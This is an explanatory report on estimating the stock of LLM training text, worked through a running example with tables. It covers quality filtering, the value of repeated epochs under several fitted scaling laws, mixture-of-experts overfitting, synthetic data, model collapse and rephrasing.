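Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained over 2,000 models on 23 differently processed versions of Common Crawl. Their scaling curves cross repeatedly, so a filter that does better than another with little compute can do worse with more. The best filter also depends on whether compute, data or model size is the scarce resource. Filtering changed the best number of tokens per parameter too, by a factor of up to 182 at the compute used for Llama 3.1. That figure is a long extrapolation from models of at most 8 billion parameters, but it's another reason to treat the rule of 20 tokens per parameter as approximate.

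The table below shows how the choice of filter affects the running example. The last column assumes that repetition multiplies each stock by the same factor.

| Share kept | Unique tokens | Passes in a 400-trillion-token run | Exhaustion date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51 trillion | about 8 | nine to ten months earlier |
| 20% | 102 trillion | about 4 | around the start of 2028 |
| 40% | 204 trillion | about 2 | nine to ten months later |

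A developer running short of text can loosen the filter, which moves it down this table. The share kept therefore depends partly on how scarce text is, and a forecaster who assumes today's share will predict the shortage somewhat too early.

### What counts as quality

All of this assumes that someone can tell good text from bad, and there is no accepted way to do so. Villalobos and colleagues use a working definition in which one dataset is of higher quality than another if training on it gives a better model at a similar dataset size. This is sensible, but which dataset counts as better can then change with the size of the model, the length of the run and the test used to compare models. Ardalani and colleagues compared their rule-based filters on 21 kinds of test text, from patents to film subtitles, and the filters' rankings agreed only moderately from one kind to another.

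Li and colleagues found that human judgments of quality were of little use for choosing training text. Their team and Ardalani's also tried PageRank, which scores a page by the links pointing to it, but neither team's models improved on the baseline.

In practice, developers judge a filter by benchmark scores, which can hide the loss of knowledge that the benchmarks don't test. FineWeb-Edu used Llama 3 to look for grade-school and middle-school knowledge, partly to avoid favouring highly technical pages. MMLU and ARC consist of exam questions, so text that resembles school material helps with both. The filter also cut the share of pages about business, law, entertainment, travel and property. A page about a small town's bus routes or the repair of a discontinued pump would probably score badly too, and no benchmark covers either topic. If that page was the only source for a fact, the model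 can't learn the fact, even though its average benchmark score goes up.

The FineWeb team didn't test rare facts directly, but other measurements support the same conclusion. FineWeb-Edu models predict Wikipedia and academic papers better than FineWeb models do, but predict general web pages and Reddit posts worse. Su and colleagues compared the two FineWeb-Edu cut-offs in training runs of a trillion tokens. The stricter cut-off raised the score on ARC's harder questions from 44.7% to 48.0%, but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, from 75.4% to 70.7%. The average over ten tests was 53.2% for both cut-offs, although the looser one left about five times as much unique text.

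## Working out what repeated text is worth

After filtering, the running example has 102 trillion unique tokens. To count repeated passes over them, a forecaster needs to know how much a repeated token is worth relative to a new one.

### The effective-data formula

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, worked out the rate that Villalobos and colleagues rely on. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on samples of a cleaned web crawl called C4. They varied the amount of unique text and the number of epochs, or full passes over that text.

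They assumed that each pass is worth slightly less than the one before, by a constant fraction δ. If U is the number of unique tokens, the first pass is worth U, the second (1 − δ)U, the third (1 − δ)²U, and so on. Adding up this series and simplifying gives:

effective data = U(1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

R is the number of extra epochs after the first, so four passes means R = 3. R* is a constant, about 15.4, that the team fitted to 182 of its runs. At that value, each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one. For four passes, e^(−3/15.4) is 0.823, so the effective data is U(1 + 15.4 × 0.177), or 3.7U. As R grows, the exponential term approaches zero and the effective data approaches (1 + R*)U, about 16 times the unique data.

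| Passes | Worth, as a multiple of the unique text | Value per token read | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 102 trillion |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.98 | 200 trillion |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.93 | 380 trillion |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.83 | 680 trillion |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.66 | 1,080 trillion |
| 40 | 15.2 | 0.38 | 1,550 trillion |
| No limit | 16.4 | 0 | 1,670 trillion |

The best evidence for the four-pass figure is the team's largest comparison. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had only 0.5% higher loss on unseen text than the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens. For a 4.2-billion-parameter model, scores on 19 language tasks did not differ significantly up to about four passes, then began to drop.

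Villalobos and colleagues interpret these results to mean that repetition can multiply a dataset by at most 3 to 15. The 3 and the 15 are probably the values of R* from two versions of the formula. The version above also discounts parameters when a model is too large for its data. A simpler version discounts only repeated data, fits slightly worse and has an R* of 2.9. They kept the 3 but reduced the 15 to 5, because developers usually make between one and four passes and reaching 15 would take a very inefficient training run. The table supports this, since forty passes over the running example's text would mean reading 4,080 trillion tokens to get the value of 1,550 trillion, which would waste more than 60% of the compute. A multiplier of 5 takes between five and six passes, slightly more than usual practice.

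### When another pass makes the model worse

In this formula, an extra pass can be worthless but never harmful. Real models do get worse after too many passes because they overfit, memorising their training text at the expense of patterns that carry over to new text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some of their own runs, including ones with 44 epochs. When they fitted R*, they left out runs that they could identify as harmed by excess epochs or parameters, since the formula could not represent them, and they expected better-regulated training to prevent the problem.

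Lovelace and colleagues put the harm into the law itself. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs, and fitted the ordinary Chinchilla law to the runs with a single epoch. Then they used it to predict the longer runs as if every repeated token were new. The gap between the predicted and the actual loss is the cost of repetition. It was larger for bigger models and smaller datasets, and each extra epoch added more to it than the last. The simplest of their laws adds one term for this cost:

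L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The third term now counts repeated tokens as if they were new. The last term is the overfitting penalty, which rises with the number of extra epochs, R, and with the number of parameters per unique token, N/U. P is a constant, about 0.023 in these runs. This law explains 95% of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. A version with four fitted constants explains 99%. The penalty also improves the fit to the runs published by Muennighoff and colleagues, but P is one-eighth as large there, so its size clearly depends on the training setup.

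Lovelace and colleagues also ran a more demanding test. For each of three combinations of unique text and compute, they calculated the model size and number of epochs that each law predicts to be best, then trained all nine models. They used the four-constant version of their own law. The last column gives perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Unique tokens and compute | Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
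|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5×10^18 FLOP | Chinchilla | 280 million | 12 | 25.31 |
| | Muennighoff and colleagues | 500 million | 7 | 23.91 |
| | Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million | 5 | 22.90 |
| 500 million, 1×10^19 FLOP | Chinchilla | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
| | Muennighoff and colleagues | 550 million | 6 | 18.65 |
| | Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
| 500 million, 2×10^19 FLOP | Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
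| | Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| | Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The new law chose the best model each time, and that model was larger and trained for fewer passes. The lower two groups of rows are the most informative because they use the same 500 million tokens and differ only in compute. Doubling the compute improved the model chosen by the new law, which includes the penalty, but made the models chosen by the two older laws worse.

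Muennighoff and colleagues had given the opposite advice, to put most extra compute into more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced this to the constants in the underlying Chinchilla law, which Muennighoff's team had fitted to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs instead of its own. Those constants explain only 71% of the variation among the Muennighoff team's single-epoch runs, which involve no repetition. Constants fitted to the team's own runs explain 99%, and using them changes the advice to larger models and fewer epochs.

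The penalty also depends on how developers train the model. Weight decay is a standard setting that pulls parameters towards zero at every step, which makes memorising harder. Increasing it tenfold cut P by about 70% but raised the loss in single-epoch runs. Stronger weight decay is one of several new training methods that get more out of a fixed dataset.

### Measuring the value directly

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of five sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, on different amounts of new text. This gave them a curve of loss against new tokens for each size. They then trained the same models on repeated text and used the curves to find how many new tokens would have produced the same loss. This method avoided fitting a law to all the runs at once.

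In a separate run, for example, a model with 59 million parameters made two passes over 25 billion tokens. The team would expect the same loss from 46.2 billion new tokens, so the second pass was worth 21.2 billion new tokens, or 0.85 of a new token for each repeated one. This estimate is much less precise than the loss measurement behind it. Changing the loss by 0.002 bits per byte in either direction, the smallest difference the researchers treat as real, would give a value between 0.63 and 1.12.

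Across the main set of runs, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. The average then fell with each extra pass, and reached one half at about this number of epochs:

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

D includes repeated tokens, as it does in C = 6ND. At the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 20^0.24 is 2.05, so the half-value point is 5.5 epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, it is 10.6 epochs. The measured values were 4.0 to 5.3 epochs at ratios up to 20 and 10.0 to 11.8 at 300, so the formula gives slightly high values at the low end. Overtrained models can repeat their data more because, as text per parameter increases, the harm from repeating falls faster than the benefit of new text.

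Muennighoff and colleagues' formula reaches the same half-value point only after about 25 epochs. Some runs did worse than either formula would predict. Chai and Xiong could compare 80 repeated runs with a single pass over the same text, and 21 of them ended with a higher loss than the single pass, so the repeated tokens in those runs had negative value.

This is consistent with the finding that four epochs on the same text give almost the same loss as training on unique text. Chai and Xiong's own fit puts the difference at about 0.01 bits per byte at 20 tokens per parameter. But loss falls slowly as data increases, so a small rise in loss can cancel the benefit of many tokens. In the running example, if each repeated token is worth roughly 0.6 of a unique one, four passes are worth 2.8 times the unique text instead of 3.7. The effective stock falls to about 290 trillion tokens, and the exhaustion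 date comes four months earlier.

### Whether larger models tolerate less repetition

Scaling studies have disagreed about whether repeated data harms larger models more. In 2023 Xue and colleagues found that larger models are more prone to overfit when they repeat a small dataset, according to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026). Other experiments found that size had little effect, or even the opposite effect. Chai and Xiong attribute most of the disagreement to what each study held constant as its models grew. In their runs, the harm from repetition is almost proportional to R × N/U, the same combination as in Lovelace and colleagues' simplest penalty. A larger N increases the harm only if U does not grow with it.

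They checked this with three further experiments. When every model had the same billion unique tokens, the loss was lowest after about 15 epochs at 127 million parameters and after about 4 at 2 billion. When the unique text grew with the model, at 2.5 tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs for web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The last experiment trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter, half of them from text repeated eight times. The penalty for repetition was smaller in larger models. At 1.2 billion parameters it was a third lower than at 45 million for web text, and a fifth lower for code.

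The experiment with a fixed billion tokens matters most to a forecast once the stock of text runs out. Until then, a developer can collect more text for each larger model and keep the number of passes roughly steady. After that, U stops growing, and every increase in model size reduces the number of passes worth making.

The same dependence makes small trials misleading. *Repetition Mismatch* points out that a trial and the full run may use the same mixture of sources but repeat a scarce source at very different rates. Suppose a source has a billion tokens and makes up 1% of the mixture. A trial of 10 billion tokens uses a tenth of the source, while a full run of 10 trillion tokens goes through it 100 times. The mixture that looks best in the trial could therefore be a poor choice for the full run.

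Researchers still disagree about how R* changes with the number of unique tokens per parameter. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, kept the effective-data formula but let R* vary with the model and its data. In their fit, R* shrinks as models grow and as unique tokens per parameter increase, whereas Chai and Xiong found that R* rises with tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong suspect the difference comes from the other team's method, which works backwards from a fitted law and so turns small errors in loss into large errors in tokens. When they applied that method to their own runs, the trend with tokens per parameter disappeared.

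Their direct measurements are more convincing on this point, but their runs used no weight decay or other protection against overfitting. Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay for different model sizes, which is closer to what a developer short of text would do.

### Models with many experts

Nearly all of these results come from dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many small sub-networks and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Such a model has far more total parameters than active parameters, which are the ones it uses for a given token.

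*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared dense models with mixtures of experts at equal compute, with up to 1 billion active and 8.5 billion total parameters. Repeating text eight times did little harm to small dense models, while harm to mixtures with the same number of active parameters began at four repeats. The mixtures performed better than the dense models on new text, but worse by 32 repeats. A dense model with 200 million parameters overfitted about as much as mixtures with similar total size and only 80 million active parameters, so overfitting seems to depend on total rather than active parameters.

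This may be partly because the router settles early on which expert gets each token. A tenth of the way through training, it sent 60% of test tokens to the same main expert as at the previous check. By the end, it did so for more than 95%. Each expert therefore trains repeatedly on the same small portion of the text. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during training, considerably reduced the damage, but no method made repeated text as good as new text.

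The formula C = 6ND uses active parameters for N, because those determine how much compute it takes to process a token. If overfitting depends on total parameters, a forecaster who takes N from the compute budget will underestimate the penalty. For a model with ten times as many total parameters as active ones, N/U would be ten times the forecaster's figure.

### Uneven repetition

Developers rarely repeat all their training data equally. Jha and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-3 went through Wikipedia 3.4 times in training but did not finish one pass over its web crawl. Some repetition is accidental, because deduplication misses some copies of the same document.

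*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage repetition can do. In each run, 90% of the tokens were new and 10% came from a separate pool of repeated documents. The researchers varied the size of the pool, so a smaller pool meant more repeats of each document. Loss was highest at an intermediate pool size. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was about 155 repeats of a pool of 4.5 million tokens. For one with 34 million parameters, it was about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens.

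The team thinks the peak occurs because a model with limited capacity fits the repeated documents at the expense of the rest. They reproduced the peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated samples, so it does not seem unique to language models.

The worst repeat counts raised the loss by only 1 to 4%, but they wasted a much larger share of the compute. The 344-million-parameter model did no better than a run without repetition that used 67% as much compute, so 33% was wasted. If the model had merely learned nothing from the repeated tokens, the waste would have been nearer to 10%. The 33% estimate relies on a curve through only six baseline runs and could be off by a fair amount, but the peak in loss appeared at every model size.

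How the repeats are arranged also matters. Chai and Xiong found that repeating a third of the training tokens four times was slightly worse than repeating half of them twice, although both runs had the same amount of unique text. Going through each portion of the dataset several times in a row was far worse than going through it once per epoch. Repeating code also became harmful after fewer epochs than repeating prose. After 16 epochs, a small model trained on code was well past its best performance, while one trained on books was still not getting worse.

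New text on a similar subject can reduce the harm from repetition. Jha and colleagues mixed repeated scientific papers with web pages that the model saw only once, and the papers did less harm when they made up a smaller share of the mixture. They saw no such benefit with repeated code. They also found that one pass over unfiltered web text produced a better model than 32 passes over strictly filtered text, which again favours looser filters in long runs.

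The four equal passes in the running example are fairly mild repetition. A developer who wanted 16 passes over the best text would have to use weaker text less often to keep the total the same, and a single multiplier cannot represent that choice.

### Extending the results to frontier models

At 20 tokens per parameter, a run that made four passes over 102 trillion tokens would train a model of about 20 trillion parameters. Nobody has published a controlled test of repetition anywhere near that size.

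| Study | Largest models |
|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion parameters |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 1 billion for the fit, 5 billion for checks |
| Chai and Xiong | 361 million for the main runs, 2 billion in others |
| Qin and colleagues | 600 million |
| Jha and colleagues | 1 billion active, 8.5 billion total |
| Chudnovsky and colleagues | 344 million |

Like the running example, Muennighoff and colleagues' 8.7-billion-parameter run made four passes over its data and read about 20 tokens per parameter, but its model and unique dataset were both about 2,300 times smaller. How much the larger run would gain from repetition depends on which quantity stays the same between the two runs.

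A forecaster who uses the multiplier of 3.7 assumes that a repeated token keeps the same value relative to a new one. But if the extra loss from using repeated text instead of new text depends only on R × N/U, it stays at about 0.011 for both models, and the relative value changes. On the published Chinchilla constants, four times as much new text would lower the small model's loss by about 0.14, so an extra 0.011 hardly matters. The large model's loss would fall by only 0.016, and the extra loss would cancel two-thirds of that gain. Four passes would then be worth only about 1.5 times the unique text for the large model.

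Chai and Xiong's results seem to support a constant value, because their half-value point barely changed with model size. That may be partly a coincidence. The table that converts tokens into numbers held more than half of the parameters in their smallest model and 15% in their largest. Their formula for the repetition penalty includes those parameters, so the penalty at a given ratio of tokens to other parameters fell by nearly half from the smallest model to the largest. The benefit of new text happened to fall by about as much. In even larger models, the table holds a negligible share of the parameters, so the penalty would level off while the benefit kept falling.

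Repeated text is worth even less under Qin and colleagues' law. At the size of the running example, the law gives an R* of about 0.1, so no number of passes would be worth more than 1.1 times the unique text.

| Assumption | Four passes are worth | Effective stock | Exhaustion date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective-data formula, R* = 15.4 | 3.7 times the unique text | 380 trillion | around the start of 2028 |
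| Each repeated token is worth 0.6 of a new one | 2.8 times | 290 trillion | four months earlier |
| Same rise in loss as in the 8.7-billion-parameter run | 1.5 times | 150 trillion | about a year earlier |
| Qin and colleagues' law | 1.1 times | 110 trillion | about 17 months earlier |

Some of the fitted laws fail when extrapolated this far. With ordinary weight decay, the four-constant version of Lovelace and colleagues' penalty would add 1.7 to the large model's loss, nearly doubling it. With strong weight decay and refitted constants, it would add 0.0004. Lovelace and colleagues say they cannot confirm their exponents at frontier scale. Chudnovsky and colleagues' trend for the most harmful number of repeats falls to about six at 10 billion parameters and to an impossible value below one at 70 billion.

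The multiplier of 3.7 is therefore nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle. Developers can recover some of the difference with stronger weight decay or dropout, and they will have good reason to try once new text is scarce. Even if repetition were worth nothing, the exhaustion date would come only a year and a half earlier, in mid-2026.

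## Counting synthetic data

The 380 trillion tokens in the running example are all human writing, but developers also train on text that models produce. Almost a third of NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset is synthetic. A model can generate as many tokens as developers will pay for, so adding them all to the stock would make the total meaningless. Forecasters need to know how much a new model learns from synthetic tokens beyond what it would learn from the human text alone.

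How to count synthetic data depends on how developers make it. The term refers to at least four things, and only one clearly adds information that the human text lacks. The last column of the table covers frontier models, the most capable at any given time, because they will run short of text first.

| Kind of synthetic data | Source of new information | Can it enlarge the stock at the frontier? |
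|---|---|---|
| Human text that a model has rephrased | The original human text | A little, as a better form of repetition |
| Text that a model writes from scratch | The writing model's own training data | Hardly |
| A stronger model's answers, used to teach a weaker one | The stronger model's training data | No, because there is no stronger model |
| Solutions that a checker has confirmed | The checker | Yes, in subjects that have one |

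### Where the information comes from

In rephrasing, a model rewrites an existing page, for example in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers. The facts come from the page, and anything extra is either something the rewriting model learned elsewhere or a mistake. A model trained on the result can still benefit from seeing the same facts in different words and cleaner prose. Rephrasing is therefore most like another pass over the same text.

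A model can also write new text from little more than a topic. It draws only on what it learned in training, so if its successor trains on the same human text, the generated text adds no facts that aren't already there. It may still help by spelling out reasoning that human authors left implicit. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani et al., 2025) cites the developers of Microsoft's Phi-4, who argue that textbook-style synthetic text improves reasoning in long training runs, where more web text adds little. The developers also acknowledge that it can leave a model with a weaker grasp of facts.

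Distillation, which trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, works well for companies that are catching up. The teacher may be larger and may have trained on text that the student will never see. But van Duijn and colleagues note that small students taught this way tend to make things up and often fail on rare knowledge. The company with the most capable model has no stronger teacher. It can use its largest model to train a cheaper one, but that doesn't produce a model more capable than the one it already has.

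A program that checks a model's solutions adds information from outside the model. As in reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the program picks out the successful attempts, and developers train on those. If a share p of attempts pass, keeping only those adds log₂(1/p) bits of information per solution. A problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts yields 6.6 bits, and one that it solves nine times in ten yields 0.15. Solutions to harder problems add more information but take more attempts to find, 1/p on average. The information added doesn't depend on the solution's length, so token count is a poor measure of the value of checked solutions.

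### How models degrade on their own output

Training on model output can also do harm. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe model collapse as a process that runs over generations of models. The first model trains on human text, and each later model trains on a dataset generated by the one before it.

The main cause they identify is sampling. A phrase that turns up on average once in 10,000 samples has a 37% chance of being absent from a dataset of 10,000 samples. If it is absent, neither the next model nor any later one can learn it. Rare phrases and facts disappear first, which the team calls early collapse. In late collapse, the output narrows until it has little in common with the original text. The team proved that when a bell curve is repeatedly refitted to its own samples, its spread eventually shrinks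 to zero. Models add further errors because they can't represent human text perfectly and training doesn't find the best possible fit.

Sampling alone reduces diversity very slowly in large datasets. In the simplest version of the theory, the chance that two random samples differ falls by one part in M per generation, where M is the number of samples. At 10,000 samples, halving it would take about 7,000 generations. Collapse within a few generations needs another cause, probably the way models generate text. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ForTIFAI*, point out that common generation methods favour the most probable wording, so even a perfect model would write text more typical than human text.

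Shumailov and colleagues used one of these methods, beam search. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles, which cut its perplexity on test articles from 115 to 34. For each block of 64 tokens in the training set, the model then wrote the next 64, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next generation trained on that dataset, and the team continued for nine generations. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when they kept none of the original articles, but only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of them.

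The first of those conditions is unrealistic, since no developer has a reason to discard all its human text. Results under the second already suggested that keeping a modest amount of human text prevents most of the damage.

### Keeping the human text

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of very simple children's stories. Each model then generated a dataset of the same size, which replaced the previous dataset in some runs and was added to all the earlier data in others. Loss on test stories rose over successive generations of models when the team replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated.

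They also proved that accumulating data limits the error in a chain of linear regressions, each fitted to data generated by the one before. With full replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so after n generations the error is n times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the training set at generation i, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/i². The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, stays below 1.65 times the first model's error. If a developer instead discards the original data but generates a larger dataset each time, the contributions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows slowly but without limit.

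| Generations | Replace all data | Replace, with a larger synthetic set each time | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | at most 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | at most 1.6 |

*Error as a multiple of the first model's error.*

This is a good answer to the fear that synthetic text will ruin future models, but it shows only that error stays bounded, not that models improve. In the linear theory, the first model, which trained only on real data, is still the best. The language models did sometimes improve as data accumulated, but larger datasets also gave them more training steps. TinyStories is also an easy test, because its "real" data was already synthetic, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and kindergarten stories contain few rare facts to lose. In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, error rose slowly even with accumulation, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

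### Disputes since 2024

According to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), researchers have used at least eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. This probably explains why later results seem so different. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) describes a study in *Physical Review Letters* in which a single data point from outside prevented collapse, however much generated data was used. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), by contrast, cites evidence that small fixed shares of real data are not enough.

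Both can be true, because the King's College result rules out only complete degeneration, and only in exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. The researchers have not yet tested it on large neural networks. A language model can avoid complete degeneration and still be much worse than one trained on human text. Kang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Dohmatob and colleagues in which as little as 1% synthetic data caused collapse in a small model. In that study, collapse meant that larger training sets stopped improving the model, which is a much weaker condition than complete degeneration and closer to what a forecaster cares about.

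Most of the evidence supports keeping plenty of human text in training data. *Collapse or Thrive* tested three ways of combining real and synthetic data and concluded that developers can contain model collapse. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, training loops avoided collapse only with a sufficient share of human data.

*AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, September 2026) reported on a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* whose training method let models tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse. The ForTIFAI preprint describes the same method, truncated cross-entropy. The method ignores any token to which the model already gives a probability above a cut-off, such as 90%, because models tend to give unusually high probabilities to text they generated.

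Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested it on versions of Llama and Gemma with about a billion parameters, over six stages. At each stage, the latest model regenerated all the earlier data and the team added one new portion of human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about 15%. The 2.3 is the ratio of the number of stages each model took to fall below 75% on a test of facts from its training text, where guessing would score 50%. But the preprint's conclusion gives the figure as 1.7.

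The benefit on broader tests was small. After five rounds of synthetic data based on Wikipedia, Llama averaged 61.1% with the new method and 59.4% with ordinary training. The new method already led by 1.9 points before any synthetic data was added, so it may just be a slightly better way to train on this text. It could still help when developers accidentally collect AI-written web pages. But delaying collapse doesn't add new information to synthetic text, so it doesn't increase the stock of training data.

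### Tests of rephrasing

Rephrasing has the best experimental support of the methods for getting more training data from human text. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite pages from the C4 web crawl, then trained new models on a mix of originals and rewrites. Training was about three times faster than on the original pages alone.

Kang and colleagues followed this up by training more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared text rephrased as either encyclopedia-like prose or questions and answers with textbook chapters that a model wrote from scratch.

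| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased text only | No faster |
| One-third rephrased, two-thirds web text | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster in longer runs |
| Textbook chapters only | Notably worse |
| One-third textbook chapters, two-thirds web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens, with less advantage in larger models |

The best share of rephrased text settled at about 30%. High synthetic shares worked less well for larger models than for smaller ones, which is a bad sign for using them at the frontier. Using a more capable model to write the synthetic text didn't help much. Rewrites from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were better than those from a 3-billion one, but those from a 70-billion one were no better than the 8-billion model's and sometimes worse. That makes sense if the useful information comes from the source page.

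The speed-up of 5 to 10 times probably overstates what a frontier developer would gain. Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered Common Crawl, whereas in the running example 80% of the raw text has already been discarded. Rewriting a messy page cleans it up, so filtering would likely have provided part of the gain. The team also had plenty of new web text and didn't compare rephrasing with repetition.

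*How to Synthesize Text Data Without Model Collapse?* found that models got worse as the synthetic share of their pretraining data rose. The kind of synthetic text may explain some of the difference, given how badly the textbook chapters did in Kang and colleagues' tests.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, compared rephrasing with repetition in its 2025 technical report on the model Kimi K2. It trained an early version of the model on Wikipedia text in three ways and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Ten passes over the original text gave 23.8% correct answers, ten passes over a single rewritten version gave 27.4%, and one pass over each of ten different rewrites gave 28.9%. About 70% of the total improvement came from rewriting the text once, still repeated ten times, and the rest came from using ten different rewrites instead of one. Moonshot was cautious in the full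 training run and rephrased each source at most twice.

Returns also diminish as developers generate more synthetic data from the same sources. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) turned pretraining documents into training material for mathematical reasoning, and its gains levelled off at around 300 billion tokens. This figure is less than a thousandth of the running example's effective stock, although it covers only one subject.

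Ardalani and colleagues trained models on both filtered and rewritten text. They found that mixtures of human and synthetic text did better than either alone, but the best ratio changed as models and compute grew. Changing the text altered both the exponents and the constants of the scaling law. A conversion rate between synthetic and human tokens that holds for a small model may therefore be wrong for a large one.

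### Converting synthetic tokens into new human ones

The fresh-token equivalent of a synthetic dataset is the number of new human tokens that would improve a model by the same amount. It can be measured in four steps, which extend the method that Chai and Xiong used for repeated text:

1. Train a model on increasing amounts of new human text, and plot its loss on human text that it has never seen.
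2. Train the same model on a limited set of human text plus S synthetic tokens. Use the curve to find how many new human tokens would have given the same loss, and call this F.
3. Train the model on the limited human text alone, repeating it until the run has used as much compute as step 2, including the compute spent on generation. Find the matching number of new tokens, and call this F₀.
4. Calculate the value of one synthetic token as (F − F₀)/S.

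The model that generates the synthetic data should have trained on no human text beyond the limited set. Otherwise its output can contain facts from other human text, and the measured gain from synthetic data will include the gain from those facts. A frontier developer that has already used the whole stock of human text wouldn't get that extra gain.

Kang and colleagues' mixtures show why the third step matters. If a mixture performs as well as five times as much web text, and each web token in it counts as one, then each rephrased token appears to be worth 13 web tokens. If it performs as well as ten times as much, the figure is 28. But rephrased text alone was no better than web text, which would make each rephrased token worth about one web token. The benefit came from the combination and from the poor quality of the baseline, so a forecaster cannot apply either 13 or 28 to a whole stock.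 Chai and Xiong ask researchers who study repetition to report their baseline and what they held fixed, and studies of synthetic data need to report the same information.

The compute for generation is easy to estimate. At the usual two operations per parameter for each token, a generator with G parameters needs:

generation compute = 2G × (tokens read + tokens written) ÷ share of output kept

Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute relative to training a small model. Kang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter generator, and many of the models they trained had 1 billion parameters. If a rewrite is about as long as its source, generating the rephrased third of a 1-billion-parameter model's training set takes 1.6 times as much compute as training the model. Including this compute reduces the speed-up from 5–10 times to 2–4 times, unless developers reuse the text for other models.

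For a frontier model, generating the rewrites would take less compute than training on them. An 8-billion-parameter generator would add less than 0.03% to the compute needed to train a 20-trillion-parameter model on the rewrites. A generator as large as the model being trained would add about two-thirds. Generating solutions to hard problems can take far more compute, because failed attempts use compute too.

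### An illustrative conversion

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 100 billion tokens of human text and a model with 20 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter generator rewrites every page twice, producing 200 billion synthetic tokens. The developer trains the model on the human text twice and the rewrites once, for a total of 400 billion tokens. Suppose the model's loss then equals that of a model trained on 410 billion new human tokens.

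Training takes 4.8×10^22 FLOP, and generation adds 6.4×10^21, or 13%. With the same total compute, the developer could have made about 4.5 passes over the human text alone. The table compares the two options under the effective-data formula and under the less favourable assumption that each repeated token is worth 0.6 of a new one.

| | Effective-data formula | Repeated token worth 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
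| Human text plus rewrites (assumed) | 410 billion | 410 billion |
| Human text repeated 4.5 times | 415 billion | 310 billion |
| Value of one synthetic token | about 0 | 0.5 |

If we credit the rewrites with all of the gain beyond the two passes over the human data, each synthetic token is worth slightly more than one new token. If we instead compare them with spending the same compute on repeating the human data, each synthetic token is worth between zero and half a new token. Rewrites are worth most when repetition works badly, so they are partly a safeguard against that.

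If the same ratios held at the scale of the running example, 102 trillion human tokens with 204 trillion tokens of rewrites would be worth about 420 trillion new tokens. The exhaustion date would be about a month later than under the effective-data formula, and five months later than if each repeated token were worth only 0.6 of a new one. Nobody has tested rephrasing at anything like this scale, and Kang and colleagues' results for larger models suggest the gain could be smaller.

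### Subjects without a checker

Checked solutions could add more than rewrites, but only in some subjects. Developers can check mathematics problems with definite answers, formal proofs, programs with good tests, and games with fixed rules. Even then the check is incomplete, because a program can pass its tests and still contain a security hole, and a faulty argument can reach the right answer.

In laboratory science, medicine and forecasting, developers have to check a model's answers against the real world, which takes much longer. Testing a chemistry prediction may take a week in the lab, and a drug trial takes years, so developers can't collect billions of results as they can with code.

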